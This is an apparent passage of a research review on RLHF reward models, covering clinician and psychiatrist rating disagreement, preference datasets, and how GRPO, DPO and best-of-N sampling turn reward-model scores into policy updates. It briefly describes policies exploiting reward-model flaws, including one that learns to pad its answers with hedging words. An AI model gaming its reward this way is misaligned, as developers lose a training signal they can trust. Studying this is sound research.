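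Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, tested whether the answers doctors prefer are also safer. More than 700 clinicians in at least 28 countries used an online platform called MOOVE to read answers from 13 language models to about 9,200 prompts, including case descriptions, diagnostic problems and treatment questions. They made 26,804 choices between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, where a negative score means a clinically meaningful failure.

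In 5,168 comparisons, the same clinician chose between the two answers and rated both. The last column of the table leaves out pairs with equal ratings.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated better | Both rated equal | Chosen answer rated worse | Choice matched the higher rating, when ratings differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
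| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

Elhassan and colleagues stress that in 46% of choices, the chosen answer was not rated less harmful than the alternative. Nearly all of these were ties, and clinicians rarely chose an answer they had rated as more harmful. The paper's description of preference as a "poor proxy" for safety is therefore too strong for individual choices.

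When two answers tie on harmlessness, clinicians still pick a winner, and the reward model learns from whatever else decided the choice, perhaps clarity or length. Two developers who hired different clinicians could therefore train reward models that favor different answers, even if both groups rated harmlessness identically.

The close match between choices and ratings may also be partly artificial, because a clinician who has already picked a favourite may rate it more generously. Ratings from a second clinician would avoid this. The scale is coarse as well, so two answers can both get +1 even if one leaves out a warning.

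To see what else influenced the choices, the team predicted them from different sets of features. The measure of fit is 0 if the features don't help and 1 if they predict every choice with certainty. Accuracy and harmlessness ratings scored 0.551, length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588, and signs of refusing or referring the user elsewhere scored almost 0. All the features together scored 0.731, much less than the sum of the separate scores, so the first two groups contain a lot of the same information.

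The paper calls length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, but completeness isn't a surface feature. If an answer about a slurry pit omits breathing apparatus, it is incomplete in a way that can kill someone. Some of the influence that the paper attributes to presentation may therefore reflect a concern for safety.

### Differences between medical fields

Failures were concentrated in a few fields. Clinicians rated 89.9% of answers about heart tracings (ECGs) as failing on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 38.2% in pathology, 3.6% in reproductive health and 0.5% in endocrinology. The ECG questions required a model to read an image, so the ECG figure is weak evidence about written advice.

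The "surface" features explained more of clinicians' choices than the safety ratings did in all six groups with at least 100 comparisons. Their share of the combined explanatory strength also varied, from 54% in internal medicine to 66% in urology. The six groups don't include ECGs or pathology, the two fields with the most failures, so these results don't show how well preference tracks safety in those fields.

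Comparing whole language models gives a more striking but less reliable result. Clinicians most preferred GPT-OSS-120B, which failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B failed in 6.8% but ranked second to last in preference among the 12 models listed. The paper's chart gives a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the figures in its main table give a correlation close to zero.

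Elhassan and colleagues caution that the models did not all answer the same questions. Specialties chose models that suited their work, and models that accept images more often faced difficult image-based cases. A model tested mainly on hard cases could fail often and still win most of its comparisons because the other models did worse. This may be why preference agrees with the ratings within pairs but not across models.

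The team's remedy is to reverse a preference label whenever the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This would change at most about 6% of labels in the 5,168 comparisons. Using it in reward-model training would correct labels that directly contradict the clinician's ratings but leave ties unchanged.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Clinicians rating answers on MOOVE agreed moderately well about harmlessness and less well about accuracy. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much poorer agreement on mental health. Their prompts covered suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other conditions, and varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models generated 360 answers. Three psychiatrists discussed the rubric and practised with it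 for 90 minutes, then independently rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

The main measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The numerator of the ICC is the variance from real differences between answers. The denominator adds the variance from differences in how strict raters are, plus any remaining variance. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The study also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance.

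| Factor | ICC for a single rater | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

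Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICC to between 0.223 and 0.556, still below the conventional threshold for good reliability.

Ratings differed more on answers about suicidal thoughts than on answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The average distance from the raters' mean was 0.598 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.461 points for ADHD. The difference is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

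### Low agreement on scores and opposite rankings

Raters can give different scores and still agree on which answer is better, so low agreement on scores matters less for reward models than it may seem. Suppose one psychiatrist gives a framework 5 and a checklist 4, while another gives them 3 and 2. Their scores differ by two points on each answer, but both would choose the framework. If raters differed only in strictness, with a variance of 0.7 between raters and 0.3 between answers, the ICC would be 0.30, yet all raters would rank every pair of answers the same way.

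Negative alpha values can arise in the same way. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rater ranked any answer above another. The ratings for boundaries nearly fit this pattern. Rater C gave 92% of the answers a 2, while rater A averaged 3.8. Of the answers that A gave a 4, C gave 96% a 2.

Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that some raters scored answers high when others scored them low. Differences in the raters' strictness alone could explain much of the negative alpha. On boundaries, rater C would have treated most pairs of answers as ties and contributed few preferences.

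Another limitation is that C's harm ratings were close to the top of the scale, where 5 means no foreseeable harm. They averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. When most answers get similar scores, the ICC can be low even if the raters' scores are close together. Kappa can similarly be low when raters mostly give the same verdict.

Counting how often two psychiatrists ranked the same pair of answers in opposite order would be more informative. The team has released the ratings, so other researchers could do this. If all four language models answered the same 90 prompts, as the design implies, there are six pairs of answers per prompt and 540 in total.

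### Three clinical outlooks

In interviews after the ratings, the raters described different ideas of a good answer. Rater A looked first for direct harm and mostly accepted answers that avoided it. Rater B cared most about whether the answer would lead someone to seek help, and so considered a safe but cold reply a failure. Rater C emphasized cultural context and wanted the language model to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

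The raters' outlooks are consistent with some of their scores. A, the psychiatrist who put safety first, gave the highest ratings on average (4.19), followed by B (3.76) and C (3.64). A was the most lenient because few answers were actively dangerous, although a developer might have expected A to be the strictest.

Other scores fit less well. The rubric gives higher harm scores to less harmful answers, so C, who gave the highest harm scores, saw the least danger. Jafari and colleagues instead say that C found the answers both more harmful and less helpful than the other raters did. C apparently regarded many answers as inadequate but not dangerous. The study also had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it cannot separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person.

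The rubric could lead raters to disagree about frameworks and checklists. The top score for actionability goes to a tailored, step-by-step plan with contingencies, which closely matches the definition of a structured framework. However, the boundaries factor gives low scores to answers that issue orders or are too directive. A framework for someone in a mental health crisis could therefore gain points for its plan and lose them for its tone. Raters who weigh these factors differently could prefer different answers even when they agree on the facts.

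### Would better instructions remove the disagreement?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would help. Their psychiatrists had already practised with the rubric and could explain their ratings. Longer discussion might only make them conform, and the researchers argue that it can't reveal a right answer where none exists. One psychiatrist likewise said that there is no objective test for a good response.

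The rubric nevertheless leaves room for improvement. The boundaries factor combines at least three questions:

- Does the answer explain the language model's role?
- Does it recommend professional help when needed?
- Does it avoid overstepping into diagnosis or treatment?

A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the role and a referral where appropriate, while a score of 2 is for an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps. An answer that recommends a doctor, gives no diagnosis and doesn't state that it comes from an AI fits neither description. A gave credit for the referral, and C deducted points for the missing statement.

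Three separate yes/no questions would probably remove much of this disagreement, because both psychiatrists can see whether the statement is there. They would still disagree about how much it matters, but that disagreement would show up in the weights, where a developer could see it and decide.

Clearer instructions could also make the harm scales easier to use. A scale on which a high harm score means no harm is easy to misread, as the paper's own interpretation shows. Asking the psychiatrists to rate some answers twice would help too. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the data can't distinguish a lasting difference in outlook from ordinary inconsistency.

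The case for instructions is stronger for the slurry pit. HSE forbids entering without breathing apparatus, whatever an adviser's philosophy, and raters who did not know the rule could learn it from the instructions. They could still reasonably disagree about how much explanation a farmer needs, or whether the answer should begin by telling him to call a contractor.

Where disagreement remains, Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their clinical framework before they start rating. A developer would then keep the ratings separate by framework instead of averaging them. This would record part of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call the hidden context. Jafari and colleagues have not tested the proposal. Rater A's leniency suggests that a developer might not be able to predict an expert's ratings from a label such as "safety first", and so would also need each expert's ratings on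 a shared set of answers.

### Clusters, polarization and chance

Other raters, like psychiatrists, also give the same answer very different scores. Wang, He and colleagues analysed two public datasets in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), in which several people judged the same item. In one dataset, people rated single answers from 0 to 4. In the other, MultiPref, they compared two answers.

For helpfulness, 43.5% of the rated answers had scores at least two points apart. The scores formed separate clusters for 28.2% of answers and included both low and high values for 24.3%. The figures for correctness were nearly the same. For 45.6% of pairs in MultiPref, some raters preferred one answer overall and others preferred the other.

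Wang and colleagues conclude that disagreement often has a clear structure and is more than small fluctuations around a mean. A reward model that produces a single score can't represent this structure, so they built one that produces a range of possible scores for each answer.

With only a few raters, chance can produce apparent clusters. Suppose three people rate each answer, and each independently gives a 1 with probability 10%, a 2 with probability 20%, a 3 with probability 40% and a 4 with probability 30%. This distribution has a single peak, so there are no opposing camps. I count scores as clustered if at least one value between the lowest and highest scores is unused, and as polarized if at least one score is 0 or 1 and at least one is 3 or 4.

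| Pattern in the scores | Wang and colleagues' data on helpfulness | Expected by chance in this example |
|---|---|---|
| At least two points apart | 43.5% | 48.6% |
| Separate clusters | 28.2% | 29.4% |
| Both low and high scores | 24.3% | 25.2% |

Given this match, percentages like these are not enough to conclude that raters fall into opposing groups. The probabilities are invented and real answers differ in quality, so the observed disagreement may not be random.

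The new reward model provides better evidence. Its output had several peaks for 63.2% of the answers to which people gave both low and high helpfulness scores, but also for 37.6% of those whose scores were at most one point apart. Some of the disagreement is therefore predictable from the text, but the output is a weak guide to any single answer.

Agreement was much higher on harmlessness in MultiPref, where raters agreed completely on 87.1% of items. Agreeing would be easy if most pairs contained nothing harmful, so this result does not contradict the psychiatrists' low agreement on crisis answers.

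### Where reward models track people less well

Larger groups of raters show more clearly how people judge each item. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had people rate 750 answers from 1 to 5 and compare 500 pairs of answers, collecting 25 judgements for each answer or pair. The answers responded to 50 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The team then measured how closely the scores of six leading reward models followed the average human ratings.

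The correlation fell when Jiang and colleagues kept only answers of similar quality, or only those on which people disagreed most. The same happened with LLM judges. They suggest that developers mostly train such models on pairs with a clear winner, so the models learn little about finer distinctions. This fits how Nvidia and others filter preference data.

Selecting answers with similar ratings would lower the correlation between reward model scores and human ratings, even if the reward models were equally accurate on all answers. Suppose a reward model's score is the average human rating plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the average ratings also have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.71. In a subset where the average ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.2, it falls to 0.37, although the errors are no larger.

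The same problem affects the disputed answers. When people spread their ratings of an answer over the whole scale, the average tends to be near the middle, so the averages in this group probably vary less. The smallest group of disputed ratings also has only 15 answers, 2% of the 750.

Whatever the cause of the drop, reward models can give clearly different scores to answers that people on average like equally, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Two models could therefore rank the same answers in opposite orders, with neither order reflecting a shared human preference. The result may not carry over fully to safety advice. One metaphor about time can be as good as another, but including a gas test makes a real difference to a safety answer.

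### Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Raters can also give opposite labels because they balance helpfulness and harmlessness differently. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that makes this visible, with 166,800 preference labels of two kinds. Annotators either judge separately which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless, or weigh both qualities together and give one overall preference. The team combined the work of 28 full-time annotators with judgements from AI models to make the labels more consistent.

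In the paper's example, a user asks for the most effective poisons, and one answer complies while the other refuses. The separate labels mark the complying answer as more helpful and the refusal as safer, and the combined label marks the refusal as better. The combined label would be the same if the refusal had been both more helpful and safer, so a reward model trained on it gets no information about the trade-off.

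Two raters comparing the slurry-pit answers might agree that the framework is safer and the checklist is easier to follow. One puts safety first and prefers the framework, while the other doubts that a farmer will read a long answer and prefers the checklist. Their combined labels are opposite even though they gave identical separate labels for safety and ease of following. Someone who saw only the combined labels might wrongly conclude that the raters disagree about the danger.

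Ji and colleagues also used the separate harmlessness labels to train a "cost model", which gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless answers negative ones. Its zero point roughly matched the line people drew between safe and unsafe when they graded answers, whereas the level of an ordinary reward model's scores has no such meaning. Two cost models could therefore be compared on whether they classify an answer as safe, as well as on how they rank it.

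Annotators who give separate labels can still lack the expertise to judge an answer. The dataset covers 19 categories of harm, such as cybercrime, violence and drugs, but Ji and colleagues say that medicine and other high-risk fields need additional specialist labels. An annotator who didn't know about the gas might see no difference in harmlessness between the two slurry-pit answers.

### Auditing what a dataset rewards

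Most existing datasets have only combined labels, so developers have to work out afterwards what the raters rewarded. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that derives written principles from preference data and uses AI annotators to test how well those principles explain the labels. People can then inspect the principles for unintended biases. *From Weights to Words* (2026) cites a related method by Movva, Milli, Min and Pierson (2025), which learns interpretable descriptions of preference data.

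Audits like these could help explain why two reward models disagree. If one dataset yielded the principle "prefer answers with specific steps" and the other "prefer short, reassuring answers", that difference might explain why the models rank a framework and a checklist in opposite orders. Researchers would still need to test the principles with rewritten answers, because raters who seem to reward specific steps might be rewarding accuracy.

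An audit also can't reveal a preference for gas tests if no pair in the dataset differed in whether it included one.

### Which disagreements raters can explain

Disagreement between people does not by itself justify disagreement between reward models. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Agreement would be about this high if, in every pair, 75% of people preferred the same answer, since 0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 0.63. Two people would then often disagree, but two reward models trained on many labels from that group should both prefer the answer most people chose.

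Different raters can explain opposite rankings only if the models learned from different groups, or from groups with different instructions.

| Why two reward models disagree | Could it reflect a real difference between raters? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| They learned from the same labels but have different base models or random seeds | No, although divided raters can produce a near-tie that the seed then decides | Retrain with several seeds |
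| Someone used the wrong chat template for one of them | No | Score the answers again with the correct template |
| Their raters differ on whether an AI should give directive advice | Yes | Ask both groups to judge the disputed pair |
| Their raters balance safety and ease of use differently | Yes | Collect separate labels for each |
| One group of raters did not know about the gas | Yes, but the difference is one of knowledge | Show both groups the official procedure and ask again |

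The last row matters most for practical safety. A developer might reasonably keep two reward models that reflect different views on how directive an AI should be, but has no similar reason to keep a preference for the checklist if the raters abandon it once they learn what hydrogen sulphide does.

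## What disagreement does to the model being trained

An opposite ranking matters in practice only if it changes what the policy writes. Whether it does depends on how the developer uses the scores, because some methods use only the order of the answers and others also use the difference between their scores.

### Three ways to use a score

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A lead of 0.01 over the second-best answer has the same effect as a lead of 1.5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger N can make the results worse if the reward model is flawed, because the policy gets more chances to produce an answer that exploits the flaw.

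In preference tuning, the reward model picks a better and a worse answer to each question, and the developer trains the policy to favour the better one, usually with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy's own probabilities, so the gap between the reward model's two scores has no effect once the pair has been chosen. A near-tie therefore counts as much as a clear win unless the developer filters it out.

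Reinforcement learning does use the size of the margin. The policy writes several answers, and the algorithm makes each one more or less likely according to its advantage, which is the distance between its score and a baseline such as the group's average. A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

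A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). The three invented reward models from the start of the report show the difference for a group of one framework and one checklist.

| Reward model | Margin (framework minus checklist) | Framework's advantage without division | Framework's advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
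| A | +1.5 | +0.75 | +1 |
| B | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| C | +0.01 | +0.005 | +1 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes models A and C push the policy towards the framework equally hard. Without that division, model A pushes 150 times as hard as model C. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the margin.

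Larger groups behave differently if they contain some poor answers. Suppose model C scores a framework 0.31, a checklist 0.30 and two vague answers 0.10 each. The advantages are +1.05 for the framework, +0.95 for the checklist and −1.00 for each vague answer, so the policy learns to write more frameworks and checklists. Once it has stopped writing vague answers, a group might contain two frameworks at 0.31 and two checklists at 0.30. The frameworks now get +1 and the checklists −1. Near-ties therefore matter most late in training, when all the answers are competent.

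### Does the division do harm in practice?

A full-sized update is a problem if the small margin is mostly noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) treats each observed score as the true score plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. In a group of $G$ answers, the error in an answer's distance from the group average has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1 - 1/G}$. If $G = 8$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and an answer is truly 0.2 better than average, it has a 33% chance of scoring below average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores can magnify the resulting update in the wrong direction, though it doesn't cause the error.

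*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this on open-ended requests with a Bradley–Terry reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, removing the division raised the policy's win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing in Arena-Hard. The division made little difference on mathematics problems, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. The paper concludes that the division helps when scores are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together.

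Other results are more mixed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports that the division made practically no difference for groups of two on a set of opinion questions, and gave slightly worse results for groups of four. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), the reward for recommending an item was the share of 40 people who had named it. With the division, one person's vote could have the same effect as all 40. Training broke down in one such set-up but worked in another that also controlled the length of the answers, so the paper calls this amplification a worst case.

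*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) found that a method for removing noise from scores helped most in groups of answers with widely spread scores. In the groups with the smallest spread, it raised the average reward only 38% of the time. If noise in near-tied groups were the main problem, the method would more likely have helped most there. However, the paper measured success by the reward itself, which doesn't show whether the answers improved.

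For frameworks and checklists, part of the noise could be a reward model's consistent bias towards one form. *ARC* (2026) separates the variance of scores within one answering strategy from the variance that reward model bias adds between strategies. It removes the second part by having the policy use the same strategy for every answer in a group. Frameworks would then be compared only with other frameworks, so a bias towards checklists could not affect the comparison. But the policy would get no signal about which form is safer, so someone would have to decide that separately.

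### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, September 2024) contains the most direct test of how different rankings affect a policy. The paper introduced a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, and checked it by training nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored the same 128,000 answers. For each reward model, the team paired its top answer to each prompt with one from further down its ranking, then trained a copy on these pairs with DPO. Apart from chance, the copies could differ only because the reward models had ranked the answers differently.

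Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the copies and three unaltered models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days. The best copy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216, and the worst, trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, scored 1172. On the Elo scale, this 44-point gap means the better copy would win about 56% of votes between the two. The original model scored 1178. Four copies scored slightly below it, all within the margin of error, so training with these four reward models produced no detectable improvement.

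A reward model's size did not predict the score of the copy trained with it. The copy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 1204, while the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version scored 1173. The copy trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B also scored 1173, although that reward model later came first in Luo and colleagues' discrepancy competition. Its agreement with Claude on disputed pairs evidently did not guarantee a policy that people preferred.

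Frick and colleagues then looked for measurements of the reward models that predicted these scores. Accuracy on 16,038 earlier human votes predicted them best, and the benchmark's correlation with the outcome reached 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with it. A reward model's result in its weakest categories was a better predictor than its average, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The team suggests that a policy can exploit any weakness during training, which would be worrying for a reward model that is accurate on most topics but unreliable on confined spaces.

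Nine models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and that doesn't account for the many measurements the team tried. The earlier votes also came from the same website as the final ones, which may partly explain why they predicted so well. And the votes measure which answers visitors liked, not whether the advice was safe.

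### Later tests of benchmark accuracy

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 with best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. In the best-of-N test, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from the same policy on tests of mathematics, coding, facts and following instructions. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices.

The link between a reward model's benchmark score and the trained policy's performance was much weaker in reinforcement learning. The experiments used 17 reward models to train a Tulu 3 policy that started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Most reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies with similar averages, close to the 60.3 of a policy trained with DPO on the same preference data. The main exceptions were reward models built on a different base model from the policy's or trained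 on prompts unlike those used for the policy. Some of these did not improve the policy despite their top benchmark scores.

So two reward models can disagree about many pairs and still produce policies with similar average scores. But an average over nine tests can hide opposite changes on particular questions, and none of them included requests for practical safety advice.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also found that a reward model that works well in best-of-N sampling can still work poorly in training. Three kinds of reward model performed similarly when choosing among finished answers, but with two of them the policy soon got worse during reinforcement learning. A policy in training can move towards whatever answers the reward model overrates, while best-of-N sampling is limited to answers the original policy would write. Another reward model scored the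 results, so they may also reflect that model's biases.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes its benchmark of answers suited to individual users as a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. However, the rank correlations are only 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. These figures are consistent with a ranking of six reward models, and correlations of this size often arise by chance with so few models. The benchmark did better than two older ones, but the evidence is too weak for a developer to rely on it.

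### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on the signs of the margins. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the speed of reinforcement learning also depends on their size. They measure this by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy is likely to write. It equals half the average squared margin:

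$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average of } \big[r(y) - r(y')\big]^2,$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the policy writes independently. If the variance is close to zero, the policy hardly changes from step to step. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum tenfold. A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still teach arbitrarily slowly.

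To test this, the team treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained five reward models to imitate its preferences. They built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth model was perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. A policy trained with it improved much more slowly in true reward than policies trained with less accurate models. Early in training, one of the less accurate models worked better than ArmoRM. With longer training, the true reward under the less accurate models levelled off sooner and could fall.

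After one pass through the data, the correlation between reward variance and improvement in true reward was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy on the policy's own answers and that improvement was −0.28, but it depends heavily on the artificial sixth model. Among the other five, accuracy on the policy's own answers rose with variance. Accuracy on other language models' answers mostly fell as variance rose, from 76% in the reward model with the lowest variance to 63% in the one with the highest. The more useful lesson for an ordinary developer may be to test a reward model on the policy's own answers.

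High variance doesn't help if the reward model scores worse answers higher. In a second experiment with released reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own scores the most, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy. If a policy almost always writes checklists, it learns little from a reward model that separates frameworks from checklists but scores all checklists alike.

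Best-of-N sampling is an exception, because a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there, however small its margins. GRPO can also compensate for small margins because it divides by the standard deviation, but it does so whether the margins are accurate or mostly noise.

### When equally good answers get different scores

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that the source of the variance matters more than its amount. Score differences between good and bad answers are useful, while those between equally good answers teach the policy something irrelevant. They therefore replace accuracy with two measures. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better answer scores higher than a worse one. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers get the same score. Both measures count scores as tied if they differ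 by less than a chosen tolerance.

One of the paper's examples is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah won the men's doubles together, so their names are equally correct. An older Skywork model scored Cabal −15.4 and Farah −19.3, a gap of 3.9 that exceeds the paper's tolerance of 3 for that model. ArmoRM scored Farah slightly higher, at 0.032 to Cabal's 0.031, but that gap is far below its tolerance of 0.008. Both models also scored Farah below Jack Sock, who won nothing that year according to the example.

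In the Ties section of RewardBench 2, two scores counted as equal if they differed by at most 10% of the spread for that prompt. The older Skywork model had a discriminative ability of 99.2% but a specificity of only 42.4%, and ArmoRM had 93.3% and 35.4%. Reward models that nearly always recognize a wrong answer can therefore still disagree about which of two right answers is better.

The proposed remedy makes the scores coarser. It scores each answer four more times with a random 2% of the network's units switched off, and uses the variation to estimate how uncertain the score is. It then groups answers whose scores probably lie within a set distance of each other, and replaces each score with its group's rank, a whole number. Specificity rose to 52.5% for the older Skywork model and 56.0% for ArmoRM, while discriminative ability fell to 97.4% and 85.4%, respectively.

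Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with original and coarser scores from four reward models. They made 24 comparisons, covering three tests and two strengths of the penalty for moving away from the original policy, with three random seeds each. The coarser scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons, and they counted no significant losses. In one comparison, though, the model trained with a Skywork-Reward-V2 model's scores averaged 33.4 on a mathematics test with the coarser scores, down from 51.6 with the originals, because one run collapsed. The drop did not count as significant because the three runs' results then varied so much.

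Some of the largest gains on that test came from reducing how much training lowered the policy's score. The untrained policy scored 47.2. Training with ArmoRM's original scores lowered this to about 20, while training with the coarser scores lowered it only to 38.0 or 45.1, depending on the penalty.

In another experiment, the team trained a reward model to reward hedging words as well as correct answers. With the original scores, the policy gradually filled its answers with "possibly". With the coarser scores, it hedged less and kept more of its ability to follow instructions. A small preference for a checklist's layout could build up in the same way, and coarser scores might prevent that.

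Treating close scores as equal could also erase a difference that matters. For the Skywork models, the method treats scores within 10 points as potentially equal. Nadaf measured an average margin of 4.5 on correctness pairs with an older Skywork model, so if the scales are similar, many real differences are smaller than this threshold. Two frameworks that differ only in whether they include a gas test might end up in the same group, and training would then not reward the policy for including the gas test. The three tests of the method covered mathematics and following instructions, so they don't show how often this would happen with safety advice.

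### Averaging scores and taking the lowest

A developer with several reward models can also combine them. Averaging their scores cancels errors that differ from model to model. Razin and colleagues point out that it may also speed up training, because when some of the models separate the answers clearly, the combined score is less likely to be nearly the same for every answer.

The measured gains from combining models depend on how different the models are. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged four scores from one reward model, with different units switched off for each score. This did not improve specificity for any of the four reward models they tested. Frick and colleagues combined several LLM judges and matched 68.6% of human votes, compared with 67.7% for the best single judge. In *Helping or Herding?*, more varied models also worked better in combination, but the errors they shared remained.

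Averaging can also let the other models' scores outweigh that of the one model that has learned the relevant knowledge. In an invented example, four reward models learned from lay raters and one from specialists, and all five use the same scale.

| Answer | Each of the four lay models | Specialist model | Average | Lowest | Lowest if the specialist model's scores were all 2 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
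| Framework | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Checklist | 1.05 | −0.50 | 0.74 | −0.50 | 1.05 |

The average score favours the checklist, even though the specialist model scores the framework higher by the largest margin. Using the lowest score favours the framework, because the specialist model's low score for the checklist becomes the checklist's score. Using the lowest score also makes it harder for a policy to succeed by exploiting a single model's mistake.

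The last column shows a weakness of this rule. The overall level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so the specialist model's scores could just as well all be 2 points higher. The average margin would stay the same, but the lowest scores would then favour the checklist. A developer would first have to put the scores on a common level, for example by subtracting each model's average for the question. Even then, a model with an odd bias against numbered steps could block a good framework as effectively as the specialist model blocks the checklist.

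### Sending disputed pairs to people or a stronger judge

Combining the scores settles a dispute without finding out who is right. Alternatively, a developer can send the disputed answers to someone better informed and retrain the reward model on their verdicts. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, tested a version of this that looks for conflicts between a reward model and the policy. For each question, the policy writes several answers. The method measures how far each answer's score $r(y)$ and its log-probability under the policy, $\log \pi(y)$, lie from their averages $\mu$, in standard deviations $s$:

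$$\text{conflict} = \left|\frac{r(y) - \mu_r}{s_r} - \frac{\log \pi(y) - \mu_\pi}{s_\pi}\right|$$

An answer with a score 1.5 standard deviations above average and a log-probability 0.5 standard deviations below average has a conflict of 2. The method selects questions where the average conflict is high and the two rankings have a low Kendall's tau.

In the safety experiment, the policy had learned about seven categories of harm and the reward model about eight, with only one in common. A stronger reward model or GPT-4o supplied the feedback, which the paper describes as human. A separate, equally large set of randomly chosen answers served as a comparison. The table shows the trained policy's average score from an evaluation model, with lower scores for safer answers. Without any feedback, the score was 3.92.

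| How the team chose the answers | Conflict threshold | Feedback from a stronger reward model | Feedback from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.4 | 2.27 | 2.04 |
| By conflict | 1.4 | 1.59 | 1.31 |
| At random | 1.6 | −0.64 | −1.46 |
| By conflict | 1.6 | −2.90 | −3.53 |

Choosing answers by conflict gave safer policies than choosing the same number at random. Liu and colleagues also conclude that stronger conflicts are more informative, because the higher threshold gave better results with fewer answers. But the random sets, which the higher threshold only made smaller, improved 65% to 72% as much. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than the strength of the conflicts.

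One could apply the same idea to two reward models by reviewing the pairs on which they prefer opposite answers. For the slurry pit question, the reviewer should be someone who knows about the gas. A stronger language model is cheaper than an expert and worked at least as well as the stronger reward model in this safety experiment, but its own biases affect its verdicts. When Luo and colleagues retrained a reward model on disputed pairs that Claude had judged, its overall benchmark score rose while its safety score fell.

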